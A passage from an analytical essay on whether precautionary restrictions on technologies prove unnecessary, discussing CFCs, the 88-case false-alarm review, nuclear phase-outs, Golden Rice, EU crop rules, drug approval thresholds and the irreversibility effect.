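The new evidence clearly mattered, but DuPont also had commercial reasons to change sides. Environmentalists had sued the EPA to make it regulate CFCs, and a treaty would at least apply the same limits to DuPont's foreign competitors. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue and were cheap commodities that many firms could make. The substitutes would sell for more, and few firms had the expertise to produce them, so DuPont, unlike Ethyl, could expect to profit from a ban.

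### Was this an easy case?

Critics of using the ozone treaty as a model for other problems say that substitutes for CFCs were readily available. In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, Pielke examines whether the technology or the regulation came first. He also notes that governments acted on ozone with little public conflict or even awareness. Ten leading newspapers in four countries ran very few stories about it between 1977 and 1985.

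The critics are right that alternatives to CFC spray cans were already in the shops, but they are only partly right about refrigeration. Chemists knew in the 1970s which compounds might replace CFCs, but companies still had to work out how to manufacture them, test whether they were toxic, and redesign compressors and lubricants for them. DuPont stopped most of this work when the threat of regulation faded and resumed it when the threat returned. Restriction therefore helped to create the substitutes that made further restriction cheap, though it could not have done so if no workable compound had existed.

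Other features made the problem easier to solve than most. A small number of companies made nearly all the CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a reason to join.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners, do not damage the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016 the Montreal Protocol's members adopted an amendment in Kigali to phase down HFCs as well. WMO expects the amendment, which 164 parties have ratified, to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century.

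## How often do precautionary restrictions prove unnecessary?

Famous cases such as recombinant DNA, encryption, leaded petrol and CFCs are a poor guide to how often precautionary restrictions prove unnecessary. Estimating that rate requires collecting many restrictions and checking how each one turned out.

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) is the most thorough attempt to answer this question. It examines 88 cases that someone had called false alarms and concludes that only four were. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner), in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, revisits the results.

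### How the review sorted 88 cases

The team searched the literature for phrases such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. A handful of books and reports supplied most of the 88 cases. One of them, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997), is a source for 28.

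A case counted as a regulatory false positive if it met two conditions. First, authorities had to have taken binding action, such as a ban or a compulsory label; funding more research did not count. Second, there had to be at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist, which means 67–95% on the scale borrowed from climate science.

To judge the evidence, they turned first to reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), then to national agencies, and then to journal articles. If the experts disagreed, the case usually failed the second test. The 2013 chapter lists every case with its verdict:

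| Verdict | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence shows a danger | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | People worried, but no regulator acted | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | Critics dismissed one danger and overlooked others | Hair dyes and cancer |
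| Risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Regulators acted, and the risk was not real | Saccharin |

Some of the 88 supposed false alarms were very weak examples, including the destruction of the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. But the list omits the recombinant DNA rules, which would probably have passed both tests.

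### What did the four false positives cost?

In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918–19. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, but the epidemic never came. Officials stopped the programme in December, after more than 40 million vaccinations, because some people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. They knew of 107 cases by then, including six deaths. According to *Vaccine Hesitancy*, there was about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, which would make roughly 450 in all. The programme cost about $124 million, and lawsuits added roughly $100 million.

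That may still have been a reasonable bet. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion in deaths, illness and lost work. If the vaccine would have prevented a similar epidemic, spending $224 million was worthwhile as long as the chance of one was above about 6%. But one government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared, which would have avoided the nerve disease and most of the lawsuits. The head of the Centers for Disease Control thought it would take too long to distribute the vaccine once the flu returned.

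**Saccharin.** From 1977 the US government required a cancer warning on products containing saccharin, an artificial sweetener that had caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that it does not have this effect in people, and Congress dropped the requirement in 2000. Hansen and Tickner give no figure for the cost, but it was probably modest because shoppers could still buy saccharin. They also think the episode encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners.

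**Food irradiation.** Radiation can kill bacteria in food without making it radioactive. In 1968 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its approval for irradiated canned bacon, after studies in which animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. The FDA approved no new uses until the 1980s. By then, a World Health Organization review had found irradiated food safe at the usual doses.

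The FDA's caution about food irradiation could be the most harmful of the four mistakes or one of the least harmful. Tauxe (2001), in *Food safety and irradiation*, estimated that irradiating half of America's meat and poultry would prevent about 880,000 illnesses and 352 deaths a year. If the FDA's caution was the only obstacle, each year of delay allowed hundreds of preventable deaths. But the FDA has since approved irradiation for poultry, red meat and eggs, and producers rarely use it. Zlotnick, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Foodborne Disease Outbreaks Linked to Foods Eligible for Irradiation, United States, 2009–2020*, linked 155 of 482 outbreaks to foods that producers could legally have irradiated. As far as they knew, nobody had irradiated any of those foods. Shoppers' reluctance seems to have mattered more than the law, although years of official doubt may have contributed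 to it.

**Southern corn leaf blight**, a fungal disease, cut the 1970 US corn harvest by about 10%, and TIME's *The Farm Plague* (1971) warned that it could destroy up to half of the next one. The government let farmers plant more corn to make up for the expected losses, and they planted 6.8 million more acres. The blight was fairly mild in 1971, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Agricultural Letter* (1971) forecast a record crop. By December corn sold for $1.08 a bushel, 21% less than a year earlier, according to the bank's *Agricultural Letter* (1972). Farmers lost from the low price, but buyers gained. The country's loss was mainly the seed, fuel and labour used to grow surplus corn, and nobody seems to have estimated it.

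The corn case is a doubtful entry on the list, because the warning may have helped to prevent the harm. The fungus did come back, and the bank partly credited resistant seed for the mild damage. Farmers had been so keen to get this seed that salesmen were bootlegging it.

Of the four false positives, only the warning on saccharin and the FDA's refusal to approve more irradiated food were restrictions on a technology. The swine flu programme didn't restrict one, and in the remaining case the government had loosened its limits on planting.

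### Cox's objection

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the idea of counting false positives but thought the team's criteria made them almost impossible to find. Cox argued that the team had labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. In Cox's view, it sometimes treated a statistical association with a disease as proof of a cause, and sometimes relied on regulators' worst-case assumptions, such as those about how much contaminated soil children might swallow.

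Worst-case assumptions can compound in a risk estimate. To estimate a cancer risk, the EPA works out how much of a substance escapes, how much of it people take in, and how dangerous each unit is. *Perils of Prudence* reports that the agency often assumed at the first step that factories ran at full capacity, though few did. If each step overstates the true value threefold, the final estimate is 27 times too high. A reviewer who accepts that estimate may mistake a very small risk for a substantial one.

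Some of the verdicts support Cox. The review counts monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that the FDA considers safe, among the real risks. It is also extremely hard to prove something harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the international agency that classifies carcinogens had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category, and they reasonably treat this as a reason for caution about declaring a risk unreal. But if scientists can hardly ever declare a substance safe, a reviewer who waits for them to do so will find hardly any false positives.

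The verdict therefore depends heavily on who has to prove what. Under the team's rule, a restriction counts as unnecessary only if there is high confidence that the danger was not real. Suppose instead that it counts as unnecessary unless there is high confidence that the danger *was* real. The 32 undecided cases then join the four false positives:

| Counting rule | Unnecessary | Cases counted | Share |
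|---|---|---|---|
| The team's rule, all cases | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| The same, without the 11 unregulated alarms | 4 | 77 | 5% |
| The same, also without the 32 undecided cases | 4 | 45 | 9% |
| Burden of proof reversed, without the unregulated alarms | 36 | 77 | 47% |
| Burden reversed, and half of the "real" risks moved as well | 50 | 77 | 65% |

The last row is only an illustration, because Cox's abstract does not give the number of misclassified risks. The 47% figure overstates bad regulation, since some of the undecided cases, such as mobile phones, involved little or no restriction. Still, the same cases and evidence can produce a share of 5% or nearly half, depending on how the cases are counted.

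Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but remain confident that genuine false positives are rare. The data support only the narrower conclusion that critics of regulation had proved very few of their allegations.

### Costly rules against real risks

Even if every verdict were correct, the review would miss a large class of bad restrictions, those that address real risks at too high a cost. For example, a rule that saves ten lives a year at an annual cost of $5 billion cannot be a false positive, because the risk is real. But it costs $500 million per life saved, many times what US agencies are normally willing to pay.

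The Scientific Alliance, a British group that opposed much environmental regulation, gave some smaller examples in a critique on the Cambridge Network's website. Asbestos kills people, but householders have to dispose of some old ceiling coatings that contain very little of it as if they were as hazardous as pure asbestos fibre. After mad cow disease, governments stopped farmers feeding waste food to pigs, which the group considered safe. Critics could dispute both examples, but they would be arguing about cost and degree. The National Academies have pointed out that real problems are seldom a simple choice between "carcinogenic" and "not carcinogenic".

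The definition would also exclude the export controls on encryption, because the danger was partly real. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops are among the 88, but nuclear power is classified as a risk that critics defined too narrowly, and genetically modified crops as undecided. The count of four therefore excludes some of the restrictions that critics say caused the largest losses.

Harm from a scare doesn't count either if no regulator caused it. Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, is classed as an unregulated alarm. Its maker stopped selling it in 1983 because of lawsuits alleging that it caused birth defects. Later research did not support that claim, and American women went without the drug for decades.

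### Who chose the cases?

The European Environment Agency's two volumes have the opposite problem. The 2001 volume contains 14 case studies, all of them false negatives. The agency chose them from well-known hazards that scientists already understood well enough to judge the official response. Many contributors had taken part in the events, including Joe Farman, who wrote about CFCs and had helped discover the ozone hole. For the 2013 volume, the editors' advisers on topics included members of the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of scientists who study environmental and occupational health.

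These were sensible ways to find informative cases of ignored warnings, and the volumes are good evidence of how delays happen, but they cannot show how often ignoring a warning leads to harm. If governments had ignored another hundred warnings that proved false, neither volume would be different. Hansen and Tickner's claim that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives therefore has little support. They looked for false positives by testing other people's allegations, whereas the agency selected cases it already knew were false negatives.

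For the 2001 volume, the agency invited industry representatives to submit examples of unnecessary precaution, but none was sound enough to include. One candidate was the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail in 2000 because their software stored years as two digits. Programmers spent years on repairs and little went wrong, but the fear may have been exaggerated or the repairs may have worked.

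That ambiguity affects any list of alleged false alarms, because nobody sees the harm that a successful restriction prevented. Nitrites, which protect cured meat from the bacteria that cause botulism, are an example. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites could form cancer-causing chemicals. Rather than ban them, the US government in 1978 required bacon producers to use less and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year nearly all bacon had no detectable levels of the chemicals. The American Council on Science and Health still lists nitrites among its unfounded scares.

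Such lists also omit inventions that restrictions discouraged. The 88 cases are mostly foods, chemicals and medical products that already existed, so they provide very little evidence about restrictions on research or on products not yet made.

### What rate can the data support?

These sources are not enough to calculate the share of precautionary restrictions that prove unnecessary. That would require a list of restrictions compiled without knowledge of how they turned out, and neither the review nor the agency's volumes provide one.

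A government could not use even a reliable figure for past restrictions to predict what would happen if it became more cautious. Hansen and Tickner suggest that false positives are rare partly because regulators have tried so hard to avoid them. Courts, cost-benefit rules and the threat of lawsuits make it difficult to act on weak evidence. If a government acted on weaker warnings, more of them would be wrong. The European Environment Agency accepts that there would be more false alarms, but cites the count of four as a sign that the risk is smaller than critics claim. That count is not much reassurance, because it comes from a period when regulators needed stronger evidence to act.

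The closest available estimate is of how often warnings were wrong, not how often restrictions were unnecessary. Alan Mazur, a social scientist at Syracuse University, took 31 public controversies about the dangers of technology between 1948 and 1971 from a book published in 1977. Using later evidence, he judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. This sample is better than the 88 because the 1977 book listed the cases before much of that evidence existed. It suggests that about 42% of prominent warnings were wrong. The sample was not random, and even if it had been, 31 cases are so few that the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 25% to 60%.

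Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from government agencies or campaigners. Heavy news coverage made no difference to whether a warning proved right.

If 58% of warnings are valid, *p* in the inequality *p* × *H* > *C* is 0.58, and a restriction that would prevent all the harm (*H*) is worthwhile on average when the harm is more than 1.7 times the cost (*C*). If only 40% are valid, the harm must be more than 2.5 times the cost. For leaded petrol in the 1960s, the rough estimate of the benefit of acting was more than three times the cost, so either rate would have justified a restriction. A regulator choosing between a cheap warning label and a ban on a valuable product would usually learn more from a better estimate of what each would cost than from a better count of past false alarms.

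## Which restrictions have done the most damage?

The recombinant DNA rules delayed biologists by a few years at most, and the encryption controls probably cost companies a few billion dollars. Critics of precaution have stronger evidence from nuclear power, genetically modified crops and medicines. The danger in these fields was real or at least plausible, but the restrictions may still have done more harm than they prevented. A count of false alarms like the 88-case review therefore mostly misses these cases.

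### Nuclear power

Germany is the best-studied case. After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011, the German government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors and set dates for closing the rest. The last three shut down in April 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *German energy minister calls nuclear phase-out 'huge mistake'*. Environment Africa Magazine's *Germany's phase-out of nuclear energy irreversible, says Merz* (2026) reports that Chancellor Merz agrees the decision was a strategic mistake but thinks it is irreversible.

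The cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out depends on how much further coal use would have fallen if the reactors had kept running. This is hard to see in ordinary statistics, because Germany was also building a lot of wind and solar power, and it burned less coal at the end of the phase-out than at the start.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost of closing the reactors. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records to predict how much electricity each power plant would produce under given conditions. They then compared the other plants' output with and without the closed reactors, and used the difference to estimate the changes in pollution, deaths and costs. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Their 2019 working paper put the cost at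 about $12 billion a year, including the cost of roughly 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The version published in 2022 lowered the estimate to €3–8 billion a year, most of it still from deaths.

Closing reactors also removes the risk of an accident, but that benefit seems much smaller. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined 14,000 years or so, with two accidents that contaminated large areas, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one such accident every 700 years. If it cost €200 billion, somewhat more than the Japanese government expects Fukushima to cost, the average loss would be about €0.3 billion a year. An accident near a large German city could be much worse than Fukushima, but it would have to cost about €2 trillion for the closures to break even on the lowest estimate of their cost.

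The estimate has weaknesses. Jarvis and colleagues took the growth of wind and solar power as given, although the phase-out may have strengthened political support for it. European power plants also share a cap on carbon emissions, so extra emissions in Germany may have forced cuts elsewhere. Those cuts would lower the climate part of the cost, but the cap does not cover the pollutants that cause most of the deaths.

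The estimated cost of the 2011 decision also depends on what it is compared with. Under a 2002 law, the reactors would have closed by about 2022, but a later government extended their lives in 2010. The 2011 decision mainly brought some closures forward relative to the 2002 plan, but it will keep costing money for years if the alternative was to run the reactors for as long as they were safe.

### Why the replacement matters

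Kharecha and Hansen, in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated how many deaths nuclear power prevented worldwide from 1971 to 2009 by taking the place of fossil fuels. They started with figures for the deaths that each fuel causes per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution and accidents. A large reactor produces about 10 terawatt-hours a year, which gives the last column here:

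| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths per year from producing 10 terawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 28.7 | 287 |
| Natural gas | 2.8 | 28 |
| Nuclear | 0.07 | 0.7 |

Closing such a reactor leads to nearly 290 more deaths each year if coal replaces it and about 27 more if gas does. If wind or solar power replaces it, the number of deaths hardly changes. A regulator therefore cannot tell whether closing a reactor will save lives without also considering what will replace it.

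Kharecha and Hansen concluded that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths, including 117,000 in Germany, and caused about 4,900. The death rates they used for fossil fuels could be about four times too high or too low, so the number of deaths prevented in Germany could be anywhere from 29,000 to 470,000.

The total also depends on their assumption that coal would have supplied about 95% of the missing electricity. They assigned coal to every reactor that ran at more than 65% of its capacity on average, because coal plants also tend to run steadily. If gas had replaced all the reactors, nuclear power would have prevented only about a tenth as many deaths. Their forecast of the deaths that nuclear power could prevent between 2010 and 2050 ranges from 420,000 to 7.04 million, depending on the replacement fuel. They describe the forecasts as upper limits, since renewables rather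 than fossil fuels could replace much of the nuclear power.

*Comment on “Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions”* (Sovacool, Parenteau and colleagues, 2013) objected that efficiency and renewable energy could do more than nuclear power in the near term. It also argued that nuclear power saves lives only at high cost and with a greater risk of spreading nuclear weapons, that nuclear power does not suit developing countries, and that the estimates of cancer from radiation were flawed. *Response to Comment on “Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions”* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) replied that wind and solar power vary with the weather and so cannot directly replace plants that run all the time. It added that France had increased its nuclear output about fifteenfold in ten years.

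Most of these objections concern what to build next, so they do little to change the historical estimate. The case for renewables has become much stronger since 2013 as solar panels and batteries have become cheaper. The objection about cancer does apply to the past, but even if nuclear power had caused ten times as many deaths as Kharecha and Hansen calculated, the total would be 49,000, less than 3% of the deaths it prevented. The risk of spreading weapons is harder to dismiss because nobody can estimate it reliably.

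The 1.84 million prevented deaths are a benefit of the nuclear power that countries built. The harm from restricting it depends on how much more they would have built without the restrictions. In a 2017 paper in *Energies*, Peter Lang of the Australian National University estimated that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million more deaths by 2015 if it had kept getting cheaper and spreading as quickly as it did before the 1970s.

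That is probably the largest loss anyone has attributed to holding back a technology, but also one of the most speculative. New safety rules made reactors slower and more expensive to build, especially in the United States after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But utilities also cancelled reactors because demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected, interest rates were high and many projects were badly managed. Early cost trends for a new technology often don't last, either. Safety rules can account for only some of the 9.5 million deaths, and nobody knows how many.

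A restriction can also do harm if people go without what the technology provided. Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident and imported more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that people then used less electricity and more of them died in cold weather. They estimated that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident did.

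Germany's nuclear phase-out came after Chernobyl had shown that the danger was real, so it was not premature in the sense used here. Like the later encryption controls, it responded to a real danger but probably did more harm than it prevented.

### Golden Rice

There was much less evidence that genetically modified crops were dangerous. Critics of the restrictions most often cite Golden Rice. Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain. In 1999 scientists produced a prototype with two added genes that make the grain produce it too. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000–500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

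Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, calculated that India lost about 1.4 million life-years because Golden Rice was delayed by ten years. These are disability-adjusted life-years, which count years lost to early death and years lived in poor health. India loses about 2.3 million of them a year to vitamin A deficiency. Using a pessimistic forecast from an earlier study, they assumed that Golden Rice would save about 204,000 a year, or 9% of the total. Over the decade from 2002, that comes to about 2 million, or 1.4 million after they discounted later years at 3%.

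They also worked out how large a hidden cost the Indian government must have feared for the delay to make sense. In their model, the government can approve the rice now or wait until it learns whether its fears are justified. Waiting is the better choice if the feared cost is more than

*G* = *N* × (*r* + (1 − *q*)*h*) / (*r* + *h*).

Here *N* is the net benefit of the rice if the fears are wrong, *r* is the discount rate, *q* is the chance that they are wrong, and *h* is the chance per year of finding out. Wesseler and Zilberman used a net benefit of $2.76 billion, a discount rate of about 3%, even odds that the fears were wrong (*q* = 0.5) and an average wait of ten years (*h* = 0.1). The threshold is then $2.76 billion × 0.61, or about $1.7 billion. The government would have had to fear irreversible damage worth at least that much, roughly 85 times the cost of introducing the rice. Wesseler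 and Zilberman take this as a measure of how powerful the crop's opponents were.

All of this assumes that farmers could have planted the rice in 2002. Washington University in St. Louis' *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* reports that Glenn Davis Stone, an anthropologist, and Dominic Glover, a rice researcher, called that claim "silly". In 2017 the International Rice Research Institute, which was developing the crop in the Philippines, said it still had to breed the trait into suitable Asian varieties and show that the rice improved people's vitamin A levels. The Ecologist's *Golden rice* reports that after more than 14 years of breeding, the best varieties still yielded less than otherwise identical rice. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*, Stone and Glover found little evidence that activists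 were to blame for the delay.

Wesseler and Zilberman replied in *Golden Rice* (2016) that experienced breeders had expected the rice to be available in 2002, and that regulation was one reason breeding took so long. Regulators approve each "event" (a separate insertion of the new genes into a plant's DNA). Testing many events is very expensive, so developers pick one early and spend years crossing it into local varieties. Without the rules, they could have inserted the genes directly into many varieties and kept the ones that grew best.

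The reply gives good reason to think that the rules caused some of the delay, but it does not show that the rice would have been available in 2002 without them. The first version contained only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. Scientists did not announce a version with about 20 times as much until 2005, and breeders still had to turn that into a crop. If unrestricted breeders would have needed until, say, 2010, then by 2012 India had lost two years of benefits to the rules instead of ten, or about 400,000 life-years before discounting. If they would have needed until 2012, the rules caused no loss over that decade.

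The benefit of the rice also depends on how much other measures reduce vitamin A deficiency. In the Philippines, conventional nutrition programmes halved the rate among children, which leaves less deficiency for the rice to prevent. Wesseler and Zilberman chose to study India partly because they expected the deficiency to last longer there.

The effect of restriction is easier to identify after 2021, when Philippine regulators approved Golden Rice for commercial growing. Farmers had begun to plant it when a court revoked the permit in 2024, after a challenge by Greenpeace and local farmers' groups, so unfinished breeding could no longer explain the delay.

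### The European Union's rules on modified crops

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004. It has approved so few for cultivation since that European farmers grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Europeans still import large amounts of modified soya for animal feed, so the rules have kept the crops out of European fields more than out of the food chain.

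The benefits Europe has given up are probably substantial, but nobody can measure them as directly as deaths from coal smoke. A 2014 meta-analysis of 147 studies by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that farmers who adopted genetically modified crops had, on average, 22% higher yields and used 37% less pesticide. The gains were larger in developing countries and for insect-resistant crops, so European farmers would probably have gained less. Farmers who adopt the crops may also be better farmers to begin with, although many of the studies tried to correct for this.

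In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the EU's law on genetically modified organisms also covers plants produced by gene editing, which can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. Breeders could have produced some of these plants by conventional methods and faced much lighter rules. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to treat plants with a limited number of such changes much like conventional ones. Plants with more extensive changes, and those edited to tolerate herbicides, would stay under the stricter rules. The new rules apply two years after the law enters into force, so the old ones still covered gene-edited crops throughout 2026.

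### Approving drugs too slowly

A drug regulator can err by approving a useless or dangerous drug, or by rejecting or delaying one that works. Doctors can often identify the victims of a bad drug, as they did with thalidomide. When a good drug comes late, the patients it would have saved die of the disease they already had, and nobody can distinguish them from the patients who would have died anyway.

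Regulators usually judge a drug by a trial that compares it with an existing treatment or a placebo. By convention, they approve it only if a useless drug would have less than a 2.5% chance of doing as well by luck. Lowering this threshold lets through fewer useless drugs but rejects more good ones.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated which approval threshold would do the least total harm for several of the deadliest diseases in the United States. They weighed the side effects of a useless drug against the harm from leaving the disease untreated. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best threshold was about 24–28%, roughly ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer it was 1.2–1.5%, stricter than usual.

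An invented example shows why the answers differ so much. Suppose that half of all new drugs work, and that a trial with a 2.5% threshold misses 20% of the good ones. For a fatal disease, approving a useless drug costs 1,000 lives through side effects, while rejecting a good one costs 5,000. The average loss per drug is

0.5 × 0.025 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.20 × 5,000 = 513 lives.

If the regulator raises the threshold to 25%, the same trial misses only about 1.7% of good drugs. The average loss falls to

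0.5 × 0.25 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.017 × 5,000 = 168 lives.

In a hypothetical case of a milder disease, approving a useless drug leads to 2,000 deaths because many more people take it, and rejecting a good one leads to only 500. The strict threshold then results in 75 deaths on average and the loose one in 254.

The result depends on how many new drugs work. If only one in ten does, the strict threshold is better even for the fatal disease, with an average loss of 123 lives compared with 234 under the looser threshold. Loosening the threshold would also lower the share of drugs that work, because it would encourage companies to submit weaker ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already accepts less evidence for some deadly diseases, so its practice is less rigid than the 2.5% rule suggests.

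There is better evidence that regulators can save lives by working faster. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees so that it could hire more reviewers, and approvals sped up. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to new drugs had saved 140,000–310,000 life-years, and that drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Some of the harm from restriction had come from a shortage of staff, which Congress could fix without lowering the standard of proof.

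### What made these restrictions so costly?

The most damaging restrictions blocked a large benefit every year and lasted a long time. The strict rules on recombinant DNA lasted less than five years, so even a large annual loss had little time to build up. Europe's rules on genetically modified crops have lasted more than 25 years, and a reactor that closes early might otherwise have run for decades.

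The people affected also had no better alternative. Coal replaced much of Germany's nuclear power, and patients with a fatal disease may have no other treatment. By contrast, diabetics could use animal insulin while biologists waited for permission to clone the human gene, and butane worked well enough as a propellant in hairspray. Regulators can usually find out what people will use instead long before anyone can determine how dangerous the technology is.

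These losses are hard to compare with the harm from leaded petrol. The rough estimate for a ten-year delay in the American phase-down was $140 billion in 1983 dollars, or $14 billion a year. In 2019 prices, that is about $36 billion a year, or $180 for each American alive in the 1960s. The German nuclear phase-out cost €3–8 billion a year, or about €35–100 per German. The German loss per person looks somewhat smaller, but the lead figure counts only earnings lost through lower IQ, while the German figure is mostly the value placed on lives. Including deaths from heart disease in the lead figure would widen the gap. The life-years lost to the delay of Golden Rice can't be converted into IQ points.

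The ten-year delay in restricting other uses of CFCs will cause perhaps 240,000 deaths from skin cancer. If safety rules, by holding back nuclear power, caused even a tenth of the 9.5 million deaths in Lang's highest estimate, their toll was about four times that of the CFC delay.

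## Which mistake is easier to undo?

The most damaging restrictions lasted for decades, but much of the harm from leaded petrol and CFCs will also last for decades. A government that doesn't know whether a technology is dangerous therefore needs to ask which mistake it could correct later. Economists have studied this question since the 1970s, at first with examples from conservation.

### The irreversibility effect

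Suppose a government must decide whether a power company may flood a valley. It can refuse now and still approve the dam next year, but it cannot get the valley back after flooding it. When the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, it should be more willing to refuse than a simple comparison of average costs and benefits would suggest. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Economists call the extra value of keeping the choice open "quasi-option value", which the OECD describes as the value of what people learn by putting off an irreversible commitment.

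The same reasoning applies to a risky technology. In the first period, the government restricts or allows the technology without knowing whether it is dangerous. By the second period, the government has found out and can change its mind. If it restricted a harmless technology, it lifts the restriction, and the only loss is the benefits people missed in the meantime. If it allowed a dangerous one, it can impose a restriction, but it can't undo the lasting harm already done.

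As before, *p* is the chance that the danger is real. Let *D* be the lasting net harm done while waiting to learn, *B* the benefit lost each year, and *L* the number of years that an unneeded restriction lasts. Restricting first is better on average if

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *B* × *L*.

With *D* = 100 and *B* = 2, in any units, the answer depends heavily on *p* and *L*:

| Chance of danger (*p*) | Years an unneeded restriction lasts (*L*) | Expected harm avoided | Expected benefit lost | Restrict first? |
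|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1.8 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 90 | No |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1.98 | No |

At one-in-ten odds, a one-year pause is worthwhile, but a fifty-year ban against the same danger is not. The longest restriction the government should accept is about five and a half years at those odds, and six months at odds of one in a hundred.

Among other simplifications, the example assumes that the government is sure to learn the truth during the pause. If the chance of that is only 10%, and the technology otherwise goes ahead, the expected harm prevented falls from 10 to 1, which is less than the pause's cost of 1.8. The 1925 pause on leaded petrol had this problem, because a seven-month study of adult men had little chance of detecting what lead did to children.

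The example also assumes that the government restricts a dangerous technology as soon as it learns the truth. If companies can fight the restriction for years, *D* is much larger. The example ignores discounting, although discounting the lost benefits at 3% a year would only cut the fifty-year ban's loss from 90 to about 46. It also assumes that the restriction works completely, and it counts a certain loss of 10 as no worse than a one-in-ten chance of losing 100.

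### When does the prospect of learning favour caution?

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result applies when the choice is all or nothing, or when benefits rise in proportion to the amount of the activity. Many regulators instead choose an amount, such as how much lead refiners may put in a gallon of petrol. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein showed that the prospect of learning more does not always favour a lower amount.

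One of Epstein's examples is a firm that has to buy machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily do the machines' job, the firm should buy fewer machines when it expects to learn the price. If they can't, it should buy more, because it would need the machines to take advantage of a high price.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product that may harm people later, while scientists gradually learn how harmful it is. They found that the prospect of learning justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much someone would pay to avoid a gamble, and prudence measures how strongly they save when their future becomes less certain. Expecting to learn has two opposite effects. People can take more risk now because they will know more later and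 can respond better. But they may also get bad news, and prudent people take less risk now to prepare for it.

In a common economic model, an extra dollar becomes γ% less valuable when a person's income rises by 1%. Absolute risk aversion is then γ divided by income, and prudence is (γ + 1) divided by income. The condition becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, which holds only if γ is below 1. Economists usually put γ at 1 or higher, so in this model the prospect of learning would often justify slightly less prevention now.

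Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the original result. They argue that Epstein's condition and the later ones are sufficient but not necessary for the effect, so it can hold even when the conditions fail. They also argue that it holds in the example of the firm if flexibility is defined more broadly, and that the real exceptions are unusual. Fisher helped discover the effect and so may be inclined to defend it, but their point about the conditions can be judged by logic alone.

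The disagreement matters more for adjusting a limit than for deciding on a ban. If a technology might do permanent harm and the choice is whether to allow it at all, the prospect of learning more later still favours restricting it first, provided the government can easily undo the restriction.

### Restrictions can be irreversible too

That condition often fails. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the harm it prevents. A company that buys specialised equipment to comply with a rule cannot get its money back if the government later drops the rule. A patient who dies waiting for a drug gains nothing when regulators approve it. If a restriction slows growth, people also stay poorer for a long time, even if growth returns to its old rate after the restriction ends.

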